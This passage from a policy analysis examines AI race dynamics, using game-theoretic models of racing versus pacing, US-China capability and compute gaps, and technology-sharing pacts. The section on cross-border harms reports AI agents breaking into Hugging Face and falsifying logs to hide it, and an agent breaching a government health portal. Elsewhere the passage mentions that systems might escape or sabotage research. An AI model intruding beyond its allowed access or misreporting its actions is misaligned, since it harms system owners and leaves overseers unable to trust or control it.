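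It is also hard to tell whether race talk causes rivalry or results from it. *Mainframes*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns that the perception of an arms race could lead great powers to neglect safety, but it also treats the way people talk about AI as an indicator of opinion. In that case, race talk would grow along with rivalry even if it did nothing to cause it. The missile gap suggests that both explanations are partly right, since exaggeration helped speed up the American build-up but correcting it did not end the contest.

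Talk therefore probably matters most when governments are unsure of each other and would still prefer to wait. Dropping the language of a race could make each side less likely to misread the other. But a state secretly racing could drop it too, so its rival would still want to see some restraint that would set back a state that was racing.

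## When rivals hold back without a treaty

Many arguments against restraint treat a race as a single decision. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. By the paper's formulas, both will race if the harm to a state from losing control of AI would be less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the harm would be more than about 8.9 times that value, each will pause whatever the other does. Between those figures, a state wants to pause only if its rival does, but it has to choose before it knows what its rival will do.

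In a race that lasts for years, a state can slow down, see whether its rival follows, and speed up again if it doesn't. A state that abandons restraint gains less than it would if each side chose only once, since its rival will notice and race too. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms do choose only once, and one firm's caution can slow the others only if that firm convincingly commits to it, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Over time, rivals may be able to restrain each other without such a commitment.

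### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two AI firms that see each other's capability and can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research sets a threshold that rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only when the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits for good. The rate at which disasters strike, called the hazard, can grow with the distance above the threshold. Racing means advancing at full speed whatever the risk. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g, much as several AI executives proposed in September 2026.

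In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. They assume α is larger than β, so both firms gain when they advance together.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no danger. With a discount rate of r, each firm's future is worth

1/(r − g(α − β))

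times its current yearly profit. If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard λ reduces the value of the future just as extra discounting would. Racing is therefore worth

1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Comparing the two denominators shows that joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.10, pacing is better once the hazard reaches 5% a year. When the hazard varies with distance, λ is the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.

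This condition identifies which outcome both firms prefer, but it does not show that either would keep pacing if it could gain by breaking away. The table gives the value of each combination of speeds, in years of current profit, using the illustrative parameters α = 0.3, β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 25% a year. The hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

| Hazard (a year) | Both pace | Both race | Race while rival paces | Pace while rival races |
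|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.0 | 5.9 | 14.3 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 5.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

If each firm had to choose one speed forever, a 10% hazard would create a prisoner's dilemma. Each would do better by racing, whether its rival held back (6.7 rather than 5.0) or raced (4.0 rather than 2.5). Both would therefore race and get 4.0 each, instead of the 5.0 each would get if both held back.

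When each firm can see and answer the other's move at once, a firm that breaks away can no longer expect 6.7. Its rival races as well, which leaves the first firm with 4.0, so it does better to keep pacing. The 5% cutoff for what both firms prefer is then also the point at which pacing becomes an equilibrium. Without that immediate response, the two cutoffs would differ.

Racing is still an equilibrium at a 10% hazard, because a firm that holds back against a rival determined to race gets a payoff of 2.5 instead of 4.0 and is still exposed to any disaster the rival causes. The ability to respond has turned the prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game.

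Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard is higher. An equilibrium has to hold in every situation the firms might reach, including one in which a firm is ahead and at the threshold. If the leader paces there while its rival keeps racing, the leader's profit grows at gα − β and it faces no danger until the rival catches up. If it races, its profit grows at α − β but it faces the hazard λ. Slowing down for a while is therefore better if λ is above (1 − g)α, which is 15% in the example. This gives three regions:

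- **Below (1 − g)(α − β), or 5%:** racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- **Between the cutoffs, or 5% to 15%:** racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **Above (1 − g)α, or 15%:** pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not.

### The threat to race again

In the middle region, firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either departs from the plan. The threat is credible because racing is an equilibrium, so once both firms are racing, neither would gain by stopping alone. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if the hazard cannot rise above some limit, this threat works whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing at every later point.

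The threat of permanent punishment is fragile, though, because after a breach both firms would have reason to forgive each other and return to 5.0. Fudenberg and Koh also give a milder strategy that depends only on the current position. The firm behind races until it catches up. The firm ahead waits if waiting is worthwhile, and then both pace. A firm that breaks away can keep its new lead only by continuing to race, which is worth less than pacing in the middle region.

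A leader that paces has to give up its lead. Suppose the leader is at the threshold, the hazard is 10%, and its lead equals six months of full-speed work. If it paces, the follower catches up in a year, but pacing is still worth 4.6 to the leader, compared with 4.0 for racing. The leader would rather keep its lead while both pace, which would be worth 5.0, but the follower has no reason to agree because it adds no danger while it is behind. If the lead is more than about 18 months, the leader keeps racing.

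Restraint can also come too late, because capabilities above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up. In the example, two evenly matched firms would pace if they started at the threshold. But if they are already so far above it that safety research needs more than about 1.8 years to catch up, they do better to keep racing.

The firms do not always prefer the safest outcome. Fudenberg and Koh find that when both firms give enough weight to the future, there is an equilibrium in which they take turns racing. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they accept some risk of disaster.

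### Faster safety research

Firms give up less by pacing when safety research is faster, because they can advance more quickly without danger. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 5% to 1% and from 15% to 3%. A hazard of 10% would then be far too high for universal racing to be an equilibrium.

With a constant hazard, both cutoffs approach zero as g approaches 1. But if the hazard grows with distance, faster safety research also keeps racing firms closer to the threshold, which makes racing safer. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance, measured in years of full-speed work. With g at 0.5 and the other values unchanged, racing remains an equilibrium as long as the hazard rises by no more than about 12 percentage points per unit of distance. As g approaches 1, that limit falls only to 4.5 points. If the hazard rises more slowly than that,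 speeding up safety research never removes the racing equilibrium.

Making capabilities above the threshold less dangerous has the opposite effect. If the constant hazard falls from 6% to 4%, pacing is no longer an equilibrium. Two firms that had been pacing without risk would start to race, and the chance of a disaster within ten years would rise from zero to 33%. This is risk compensation, as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. The result suggests that research that raises the safe level of capability helps more reliably than research that makes unsafe systems somewhat less likely to fail.

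### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the capability. A firm that stops holding back can then race for the whole lag before its rival responds. Once the rival starts racing too, both move at the same speed, so the first firm keeps its lead.

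At a 10% hazard in the example, pacing remains an equilibrium with a lag of up to about three years. At 6%, the limit is only about six months, because pacing is then barely better than racing and a small lead makes cheating worthwhile. Above 15%, pacing is an equilibrium however long the lag, since racing is not worthwhile even against a rival that never responds. If the firms start level, joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag and every hazard, because a firm that slows down while its rival races loses profit without reducing the danger. This result is weaker than the 15% cutoff for racing, which comes from a test that also covers cases where one firm is ahead.

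Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research. In their model, a hidden system creates no profit or danger until it is deployed. A real system might escape or sabotage research before its release, so giving evaluators early access could matter for safety even if the rival learned nothing from it.

Countries may also have less time to respond to a breach the longer a pause lasts. In Gan's model, a laggard that secretly resumes development at the start of a pause needs 12 months to overtake the halted leader. If it resumes after a year of compliance, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because both sides have kept adding computing power. Detecting a breach ten months after it began would therefore be soon enough at the start of the pause, but too late if the breach began a year in.

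The leader must also be willing to carry out its threat. In Gan's illustration, a country values control of AI at 4 and everything else that depends on survival at 1. If its rival breaks the pause, restarting gives the country an even chance of control and a 60% chance of survival, which is worth 0.5 × 4 × 0.6 = 1.2. Restarting also adds 0.6 in development costs and raises the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, a loss of 0.2 on everything else. The gain of 1.2 exceeds the total loss of 0.8, so the country restarts. If it valued everything else at more than 3, it would not restart, and its rival could cheat without fear of a response. A country that cares more about survival may therefore find it harder to deter cheating.

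### When stopping is permanent

A firm cannot threaten to resume racing if stopping is permanent, as it is in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*. In that model, the danger comes only from pushing the technological frontier further, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

If rational firms can immediately see each other stop, the race ends at a definite point. If profits take the same form as before, that point comes when the hazard reaches α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit. A firm that stops earlier only lets its rival pull ahead.

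This is much later than the two firms would choose together. When both advance, their profits grow at only α − β, so they would agree to stop when the hazard reached that level. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, they would like to stop at a hazard of 10% a year but continue until it reaches 30%. If the hazard starts at zero and rises by five percentage points a year, they stop after six years instead of two, and the chance of disaster is 59% instead of about 10%. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could restart, they might sustain an earlier stop by threatening to do so. Their later model supports this. When safety research barely advances, so that pacing is almost the same as stopping, the model's lower cutoff is close to α − β.

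The race may never end if the firms must live with the hazard they have reached even after they stop developing, for example because the systems remain in use. Stopping then makes sense only when the hazard's rate of increase, divided by r + λ, is at least α. In the example, that ratio starts at 0.05/0.25 = 20% and falls, so it never reaches 30%. A higher background risk makes a firm more willing to continue, because it has less future to protect. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a more hopeful account of lasting danger, in which safety research can eventually remove it.

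When firms learn of a stop only after a delay, the one that stops first loses ground and remains exposed to the danger its rival creates. Suppose the hazard is constant at a level above α. Racing forever is then an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + β)/(rα).

With α = 0.3, β = 0.2, a discount rate of 25% and a hazard of 35% a year, the limit on the monitoring delay is 3.3 years. If the hazard were 100% a year, the limit would be 12 years. Rivals can therefore tolerate slower monitoring when the technology is more dangerous. If the delay is longer than the limit, endless racing becomes possible, but there are still equilibria in which both rivals stop.

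When the delay is shorter than the limit, both firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second. The second firm gains ground until it learns that its rival has stopped, and then it stops too. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, in which each side endures the harm of continuing in the hope that the other will give in. Here the harm is mainly the danger from racing, and the reward for outlasting the rival is only the ground gained during the delay. Faster detection shrinks that reward, so the firms hold out for less time. In the more general version of the model, Fudenberg and Koh show that once detection is fast, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

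### A rival that may never stop

So far, each firm has known that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a rival that might be reckless, meaning it will never stop. A firm that stops while a reckless rival continues gives up its position without becoming any safer.

In the example with a 35% hazard, every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm thinks the other is less than 27% likely to be rational, even if both are rational and detection is instant. With an average detection delay of one year, that threshold rises to 49%. Above the threshold, two rational firms might still race forever, but this becomes less likely as each grows more confident that the other is rational. If each is 80% confident, the chance is at most 6%.

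A more dangerous technology again makes restraint easier. If the hazard is 100% a year and detection is instant, a 5.4% chance that the rival is rational is enough for the firm to stop racing. It has so little to gain from racing that even a small chance of ending the danger justifies stopping.

At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can backfire because each side loses less by waiting for proof. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is 100% a year and each firm thinks the other is about 8% likely to be rational. If the average detection delay is longer than about 2.3 years, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately. With a shorter delay, that equilibrium disappears, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about seven months.

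### Would this work between the United States and China?

Fudenberg and Koh think the results of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* might also apply to the United States and China, but they do not adapt the model to states. The basic mechanism carries over, since each government can watch the other and change course. Governments may also have more reason than companies to pace themselves. A disaster in the model destroys only profits, but a government would also care about its citizens' lives, and Fudenberg and Koh note that taking wider losses into account makes pacing easier to sustain.

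Enmity does more to weaken restraint than to change what the two sides would jointly prefer. Suppose both powers cared more about relative position, so that α and β rose from 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.4. The benefit of advancing together would not change, and they would still prefer pacing once the hazard reached 5%. But getting ahead of a pacing rival would be more tempting. At a 10% hazard, pacing could survive a hidden lag of at most 1.3 years, down from about three. Universal racing would remain an equilibrium up to a hazard of 25% instead of 15%.

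It would also make the American lead harder to give up. With these values, a leader at the threshold would let its rival catch up only if its lead were less than about eight months. The six-month lead that Gan assumes for a generic leader and follower would only just qualify, and an American president who had promised to win the race would struggle to defend letting a rival catch up. The leader might instead offer technology to a laggard that agrees to hold back. Stafford and Trager (2022) point out that this arrangement preserves the laggard's threat to resume racing.

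Changes of government make the threat and the promise less reliable. Roussel and colleagues note that the American presidential election cycle gives weight to short-term decisions that may conflict with the country's long-term interest. In the model, this resembles a higher discount rate. Raising the rate from 25% to 35% a year, with α and β at their original values, shortens the longest tolerable lag at a 10% hazard from about three years to 2.2. Beijing would also have to consider whether the next president will keep pacing, and Washington might have similar doubts about a future Chinese leadership. Even if the current governments trust each other, each election could renew the suspicion that the rival will never stop.

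The greatest difficulty is probably uncertainty about the hazard. Both firms in the model know how dangerous racing is and exactly where the threshold lies, but nobody knows either for AI. Even if the two sides agreed on the total risk, they would also need to know how long the race would last, because the cutoffs are yearly rates. The 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues assume for a race would amount to about 5.4% a year over three years, just enough for pacing in the original example. Over ten years it would be 1.6% a year, and the two sides would prefer to race.

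Disagreement about the hazard would do similar damage. Suppose one government puts it at 10% and the other at 2%. The second would start racing even if it knew its rival would follow, because it values joint racing at 5.9 and joint pacing at 5.0. Pacing requires both governments to believe the danger is high enough, so the less worried one decides the outcome. They could also disagree about whether a new system had crossed the threshold, and one might treat as a breach what the other considered normal progress.

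A model from RAND, an American policy research organisation, suggests that incentives will continue to favour accelerating towards AGI. That could be right even if pacing is possible. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, a country that expects its rival to race does best by racing too, so a race between two powers doesn't show that they would refuse to pace together. But to start pacing, one or both would have to slow down while still unsure what the other will do.

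## How well the models fit the US-China competition in AI

Whether the United States could slow down first without losing its lead over China depends partly on how large that lead is. In September 2026 President Trump said it was about a year, according to Exame's *'Meu foco é vencer a China'* (2026). In some published comparisons, it is only a few percentage points. Most careful measurements fall between six and eight months.

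### The gap in months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Its figures stop at December 2025, but later tests found similar gaps. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as an American model released eight months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a Chinese model from June matched an American one from the previous December. Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar gap in hacking ability, which makes it less likely that CAISI's results merely reflect a bias towards American companies. According to Import AI (2026), the institute put the leading downloadable models, which are Chinese, four to seven months behind the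 best closed ones.

Smaller gaps usually come from easier tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. In CAISI's tests, it scored 97% on a set of school competition mathematics problems and the best American model scored 100%, so the set could show almost no difference between them. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and the best American model 78%. Caixin Global (2026) reports a 2.7% gap from Stanford's AI Index, and *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports a 3% gap on another set of tests. Both figures are therefore poor guides to how many months separate the two countries.

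Scores also change quickly. In late October, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was three points behind the top American model on a widely used index (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). Within weeks it was 18 points behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, which cites stronger American releases and a recent change in the tests. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, had persuaded Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute that China had caught up (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the best American models at hacking.

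Public releases may understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The two governments therefore know roughly, but not exactly, how far apart they are, which puts this race between the public and private conditions that Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled.

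### The gap in computing power

The United States is much further ahead in computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, summarizing a comparison published in November 2026, puts this at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. By Epoch AI's count, the world's largest AI data centre was already about as big as Horinger in August 2024, two years before Huawei reached that size.

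According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, estimated how much electricity the chips could draw, and combined this with figures for Huawei's chip sales. Even if the estimate were too low by half, Colossus 2 would still be seven times as large. China has plenty of electricity, but Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing with the same power, so a Chinese site with the same power supply as an American one would have about 40% of its computing capacity.

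One pair of sites might be unrepresentative, but wider comparisons also favour the United States heavily:

| Comparison | American advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 times | Epoch AI |
| Computing power available to the leading companies | 16 times | ChinaTalk |
| Share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 | 7 times | Epoch AI |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 | more than 25 times | Epoch AI |

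Chinese companies have so little computing power that they ought to be further behind than they are. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks Chinese companies recover half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, but the evidence for this is thin. ChinaTalk suspects that the full benefit of following is somewhat larger, because a follower can also copy proven methods and buy training data cheaply once it is a few months old.

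The race models leave out this dependence on the leader. In Gan's model of two countries, the laggard keeps its pace when the leader slows down, and so overtakes it. A laggard that gets much of its speed from the leader would slow down too. On the estimates above, China would reach today's American level in about seven months at its present pace, but would need about 13 months relying only on its own work.

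### Is there a second place?

On 29 September Trump said that the race with China would have only a winner and a loser and that there might be no second place, according to ПРАЙМ's *Трамп заявил, что США и Китай ведут гонку за лидерство* (2026). *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reported that he told reporters in Ireland earlier that month that "whoever wins AI wins".

The size of the prize matters a lot in the models. In Gan's model with two racers, the prize is 60% of everything at stake and the racing hurdle is 5.0% a month. If the prize were only 20%, both sides would keep most of the value whoever finished first, and the hurdle would fall to 2.0%.

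Even if the prize is large, the leader could still lose the race. If each month of lead counts as much as Gan assumes, a seven-month lead over a single rival gives a 63% chance of winning. If each month counted three times as much, the chance would be 83%. Nobody has measured this decisiveness for AI, so a government can't tell from the size of its lead alone how likely it is to win.

Several specialists doubt that the race offers a decisive prize. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even a huge advantage in AI would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker could not rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons.

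The competition may also have no single finish line. Jim Mitre, one of the collection's editors, and Colin Kahl have written elsewhere that the United States and China are running five different races. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a broad contest between two economic and political systems. If most of the gains come from using AI throughout an economy, they will arrive over years, and the country that starts second can still get them.

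The best argument for a decisive prize is that AI may speed up AI research. A model that is good at writing software can help build its successor, so a small lead could turn into a large one. The American lead in released models has not grown this way so far, since the 2026 measurements are close to the average since 2023. But this is weak evidence against the argument, because copying by Chinese companies could have hidden a growing advantage, and AI has only recently begun to do much of the research.

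Governments act on what they believe winning the race would bring. In the same collection, Karl Mueller notes that a state might attack a rival's AI programme because it expected the rival to gain the ability to carry out a disarming first strike, even if no such strike were possible. Likewise, a president who believes that coming second is worth nothing will act as if enmity were high, whether or not Fearon is right.

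### What China is trying to do

China's national AI plan of 2017 set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI, and sets targets of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Neither plan sets a date for building general or superhuman AI.

Some of China's investment fits a strategy of wide adoption. Horinger is part of a national network, begun in 2022, meant to make computing power as available as water or electricity, according to *Bajo tierra, en cuevas, y entrenando también inteligencia artificial*, from the Spanish site OKDIARIO. The article also quotes Peter Fintl of the consulting firm Capgemini, who thinks the important question is when AI becomes cheap, widespread and free of foreign control, rather than who has the strongest model. Fintl is an outside observer, so his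 view is only modest evidence of what Beijing wants.

The behaviour of Chinese companies is more informative. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that most of them let anyone download their best models. A company that expected the winner to take everything would be unlikely to do this, although it helps a latecomer attract users.

China's aims in AI are hard to infer from its policies. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that people in Washington often mistake Chinese policy ambitions for achievements. Likewise, a plan to adopt AI widely doesn't prove that China has no interest in the most advanced systems. The chip shortage makes China's aims even harder to infer, because a country that wanted to race but lacked the chips would also concentrate on cheap, efficient models. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China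 is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to the American broadcaster VOA.

A better test would be what Chinese companies do when they get more chips. Using the chips for much larger training runs would suggest they are racing, while using them to serve more customers would suggest they mainly want adoption. In the models, a laggard that cares mostly about adoption has low enmity and little reason to gamble on an unsafe system. It might still copy whatever American companies build, and so have systems with similar dangers about half a year later.

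### Which harms cross borders

VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a safety exercise in 2026 and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. VOA also reports that Australia later accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal.

Both incidents are evidence of a deployment externality, since the agents entered systems whose owners had not agreed to take the risk. In the Australian case, the intrusion also crossed a border. But neither incident came close to the kind of disaster the race models describe, and VOA does not report that either one affected China or was caused by competition. The incidents show how an AI accident could reach a rival country, but they are of little help in estimating how likely a serious accident is.

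Many other harms stay mostly with the deployer. If a company sells a faulty AI product at home, its own customers suffer, and its government has good reason to step in. Harm is more likely to cross borders if an agent can act over the internet or if anyone can download the model. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop a working cyberattack, and people who run such a model on their own computers can remove its safeguards. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Both countries share this danger, since a criminal could use a Chinese model against an American hospital or a Chinese one, but it comes from deliberate misuse rather than an accident.

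A system that escaped human control would be the clearest case of shared harm. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which an official Chinese standards committee issued in 2024, lists AI that seizes control from humans among future risks. That same year Andrew Yao, one of China's most prominent computer scientists, joined Western colleagues in calling for limits on dangerous kinds of AI. It is harder to know how much weight China's leaders give such warnings when they conflict with economic goals.

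American opinion is more openly divided. Exame reports that Trump, asked whether AI might cause human extinction, said he was worried about losing the race, not about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from advanced AI within a decade at more than 10%. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks one country pushing ahead alone would harm the whole world. Trump's government has nevertheless agreed with Beijing to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Governments can agree that such an accident would be bad for both of them even if they disagree about extinction.

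That may not be enough to slow a race. In the earlier two-state example, if one government expected to lose 60 in a disaster and the other 110, both would deploy, even though the second could have waited if its rival had been equally worried.

### Companies and governments

Private companies set the pace in the United States, and their closest rivals are other American companies. Tom's Hardware reports that almost every leading Western developer ranks between the best American model and the best Chinese one. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceX, Microsoft, Meta and a partnership of Anthropic and Amazon have each held the record for the largest. These companies would have strong reasons to hurry even if China stopped competing.

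China's developers also compete hard with one another, from large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to start-ups such as DeepSeek and Z.ai. The Business Times describes a price war in a market with more than 1,100 language models. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese companies together earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, which limits how much they can spend on catching up.

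In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. Trump played down the need for a slowdown and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings. The executives' position fits Gan's model of companies, in which only a common rule lets them slow down without losing ground to one another. The government, however, is worried about China, which such a rule would not bind.

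Amodei shares part of that worry, arguing in a passage Qian quotes that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. The race between companies and the race between states therefore reinforce each other.

### Is it really a race?

The race models may not fit this competition because they assume that a rival would keep going if the leader paused, and would then win. If China gets half of its speed from following American companies and mainly wants to use AI throughout its economy, neither assumption holds. The United States could slow down without losing much of its lead, and hurrying would help China advance. The actual race would be among American companies, and competition with China would mainly serve as an argument against regulating them.

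American policy also doesn't fit Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that a leader becomes more careful as its known lead grows. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Trump claims the US is a year ahead but still cites China as the reason not to slow down.

Their model can still explain this if enmity is high enough. A government that regards a rival's victory as a catastrophe may find even a year's lead too short. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reasoned this way when he put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as 80,000 Hours reports. But a serious pause might take years, much longer than that lead, and the harm from an escaped system would cross borders.

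On present evidence, the models best describe the competition between American companies. They fit the American government's reasoning fairly well and China's behaviour least well, partly because China's aims are hard to observe.

The most useful measurement would be how far behind China would be if the United States slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that this matters more than today's gap. Something close to a test is already under way, because Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to block distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%.

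If Chinese models fall from seven months behind towards 13, following the leader probably explains much of their progress, and the United States has more room to slow down than the race models imply. If the gap stays at seven months even though the new barriers hold, China is advancing mostly through its own work, and the race models fit much better. But Chinese companies have also been losing access to rented American chips, which would widen the gap even if distillation had never mattered.

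## Sharing technology in exchange for restraint

If Chinese companies owe much of their progress to following American ones, the United States can use its technology to bargain. It could share some of it with China in exchange for a promise not to pursue the most dangerous systems. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford and Trager, examines when such a bargain would hold without an outside enforcer. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they are not diverting it to weapons.

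### Why technology can work where cash fails

Stafford and Trager model two states whose research builds up a stock of discoveries. Each discovery is useful immediately, and any new one might be the breakthrough they call transformative AI, which ends the race. From then on, the winner benefits in every period and the loser is harmed. Research also causes accidents, which harm both states but don't end the race.

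Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one of its older ones, so the gap between the two sides stays the same. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard does any research, both go back to racing permanently. While the pact lasts, the leader is sure to finish first, and the laggard's technology improves without research of its own. Accidents are also rarer, because only the leader experiments and it shares only what it has already tried.

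Paying the laggard cash to stay out of the race can fail because the leader keeps its discoveries to itself and the gap grows. Suppose a laggard would give up on its own once it was five discoveries behind. The leader would then have no reason to keep paying. Expecting this, the laggard would start racing again at a gap of four, while it still had a chance. The leader would expect that too and stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so the deal collapses from the start. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

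Stafford and Trager find that deals based on regular payments break down when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off. If discoveries are slow, the laggard keeps the deal because it expects to be paid for a long time, and in some cases only cash works. The leader could also let the laggard use its AI systems over the internet without learning how they work. The paper doesn't model this option, but it would seem to have the same weakness as cash, because the laggard would still fall behind in knowledge.

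### How far behind the laggard must be

The paper's main example measures payoffs in units of what one period of research costs. Research produces a discovery in 40% of periods, and one in ten new discoveries at the frontier is the breakthrough. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 a period to a state if only that state has it, and 0.45 to each state if both have it. Each state's research causes accidents that reduce both sides' payoffs by an average of 0.25 a period. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 a period and the loser loses 4. Both states discount the future by 5% a period.

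Solving the model with these values gives the payoffs below. The leader's payoffs apply just after it has made a discovery, when it must decide whether to share an older one.

| Gap in discoveries | Leader shares | Leader stops sharing | Laggard keeps the pact | Laggard races | Laggard's chance of winning a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.8 | 23.7 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 35% |
| 2 | 26.8 | 26.0 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 24% |
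| 3 | 26.8 | 27.3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 17% |

When the gap is one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to accept the pact. When the gap is three or more, the leader is far enough ahead to do better by keeping its discoveries and accepting a race. Both prefer the pact only when the gap is two, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

In other cases, a wide gap is enough to prevent a race, which they call the Hopeless Laggard effect. It depends on how valuable ordinary discoveries are. With the other values unchanged, there are four possibilities:

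- If a discovery is worth less than about 0.33 a period, a distant laggard gives up without a deal, because research costs it more than it gains.
- Between 0.33 and 0.5, a distant laggard would keep going, but the leader will share technology to stop it, however wide the gap.
- Between 0.5 and about 1.03, a deal holds only at a middle distance.
- Above that, no gap allows a deal.

A leader that is far ahead has little fear of losing, so it benefits from sharing mainly by avoiding the laggard's accidents, which reduce its payoff by 0.25 per period. Sharing a discovery loses the leader half the discovery's value, so it is willing to share at any distance only if the discovery is worth no more than 0.5.

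Higher stakes can make a deal easier, even though greater enmity makes most races more dangerous. If the harm from losing is 1 a period instead of 4, the laggard would accept a pact even at a gap of one, but the leader no longer fears losing enough to keep its side. It gets 27.9 by withholding its discoveries and 26.8 by sharing them. With the other values unchanged, a gap of two allows a deal only when the harm from losing is between about 3.0 and 5.8. Raising the stakes can therefore also destroy a deal. If the harm rises to 10, a laggard two discoveries behind would rather race, and the pact works at a gap of three or four instead.

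The laggard also gives up a lot under the pact. In the example, it accepts certain defeat in place of a 24% chance of winning. A government that mainly wants to use AI throughout its economy might agree to that, but one that finds second place intolerable probably would not.

### When one side cannot see the other

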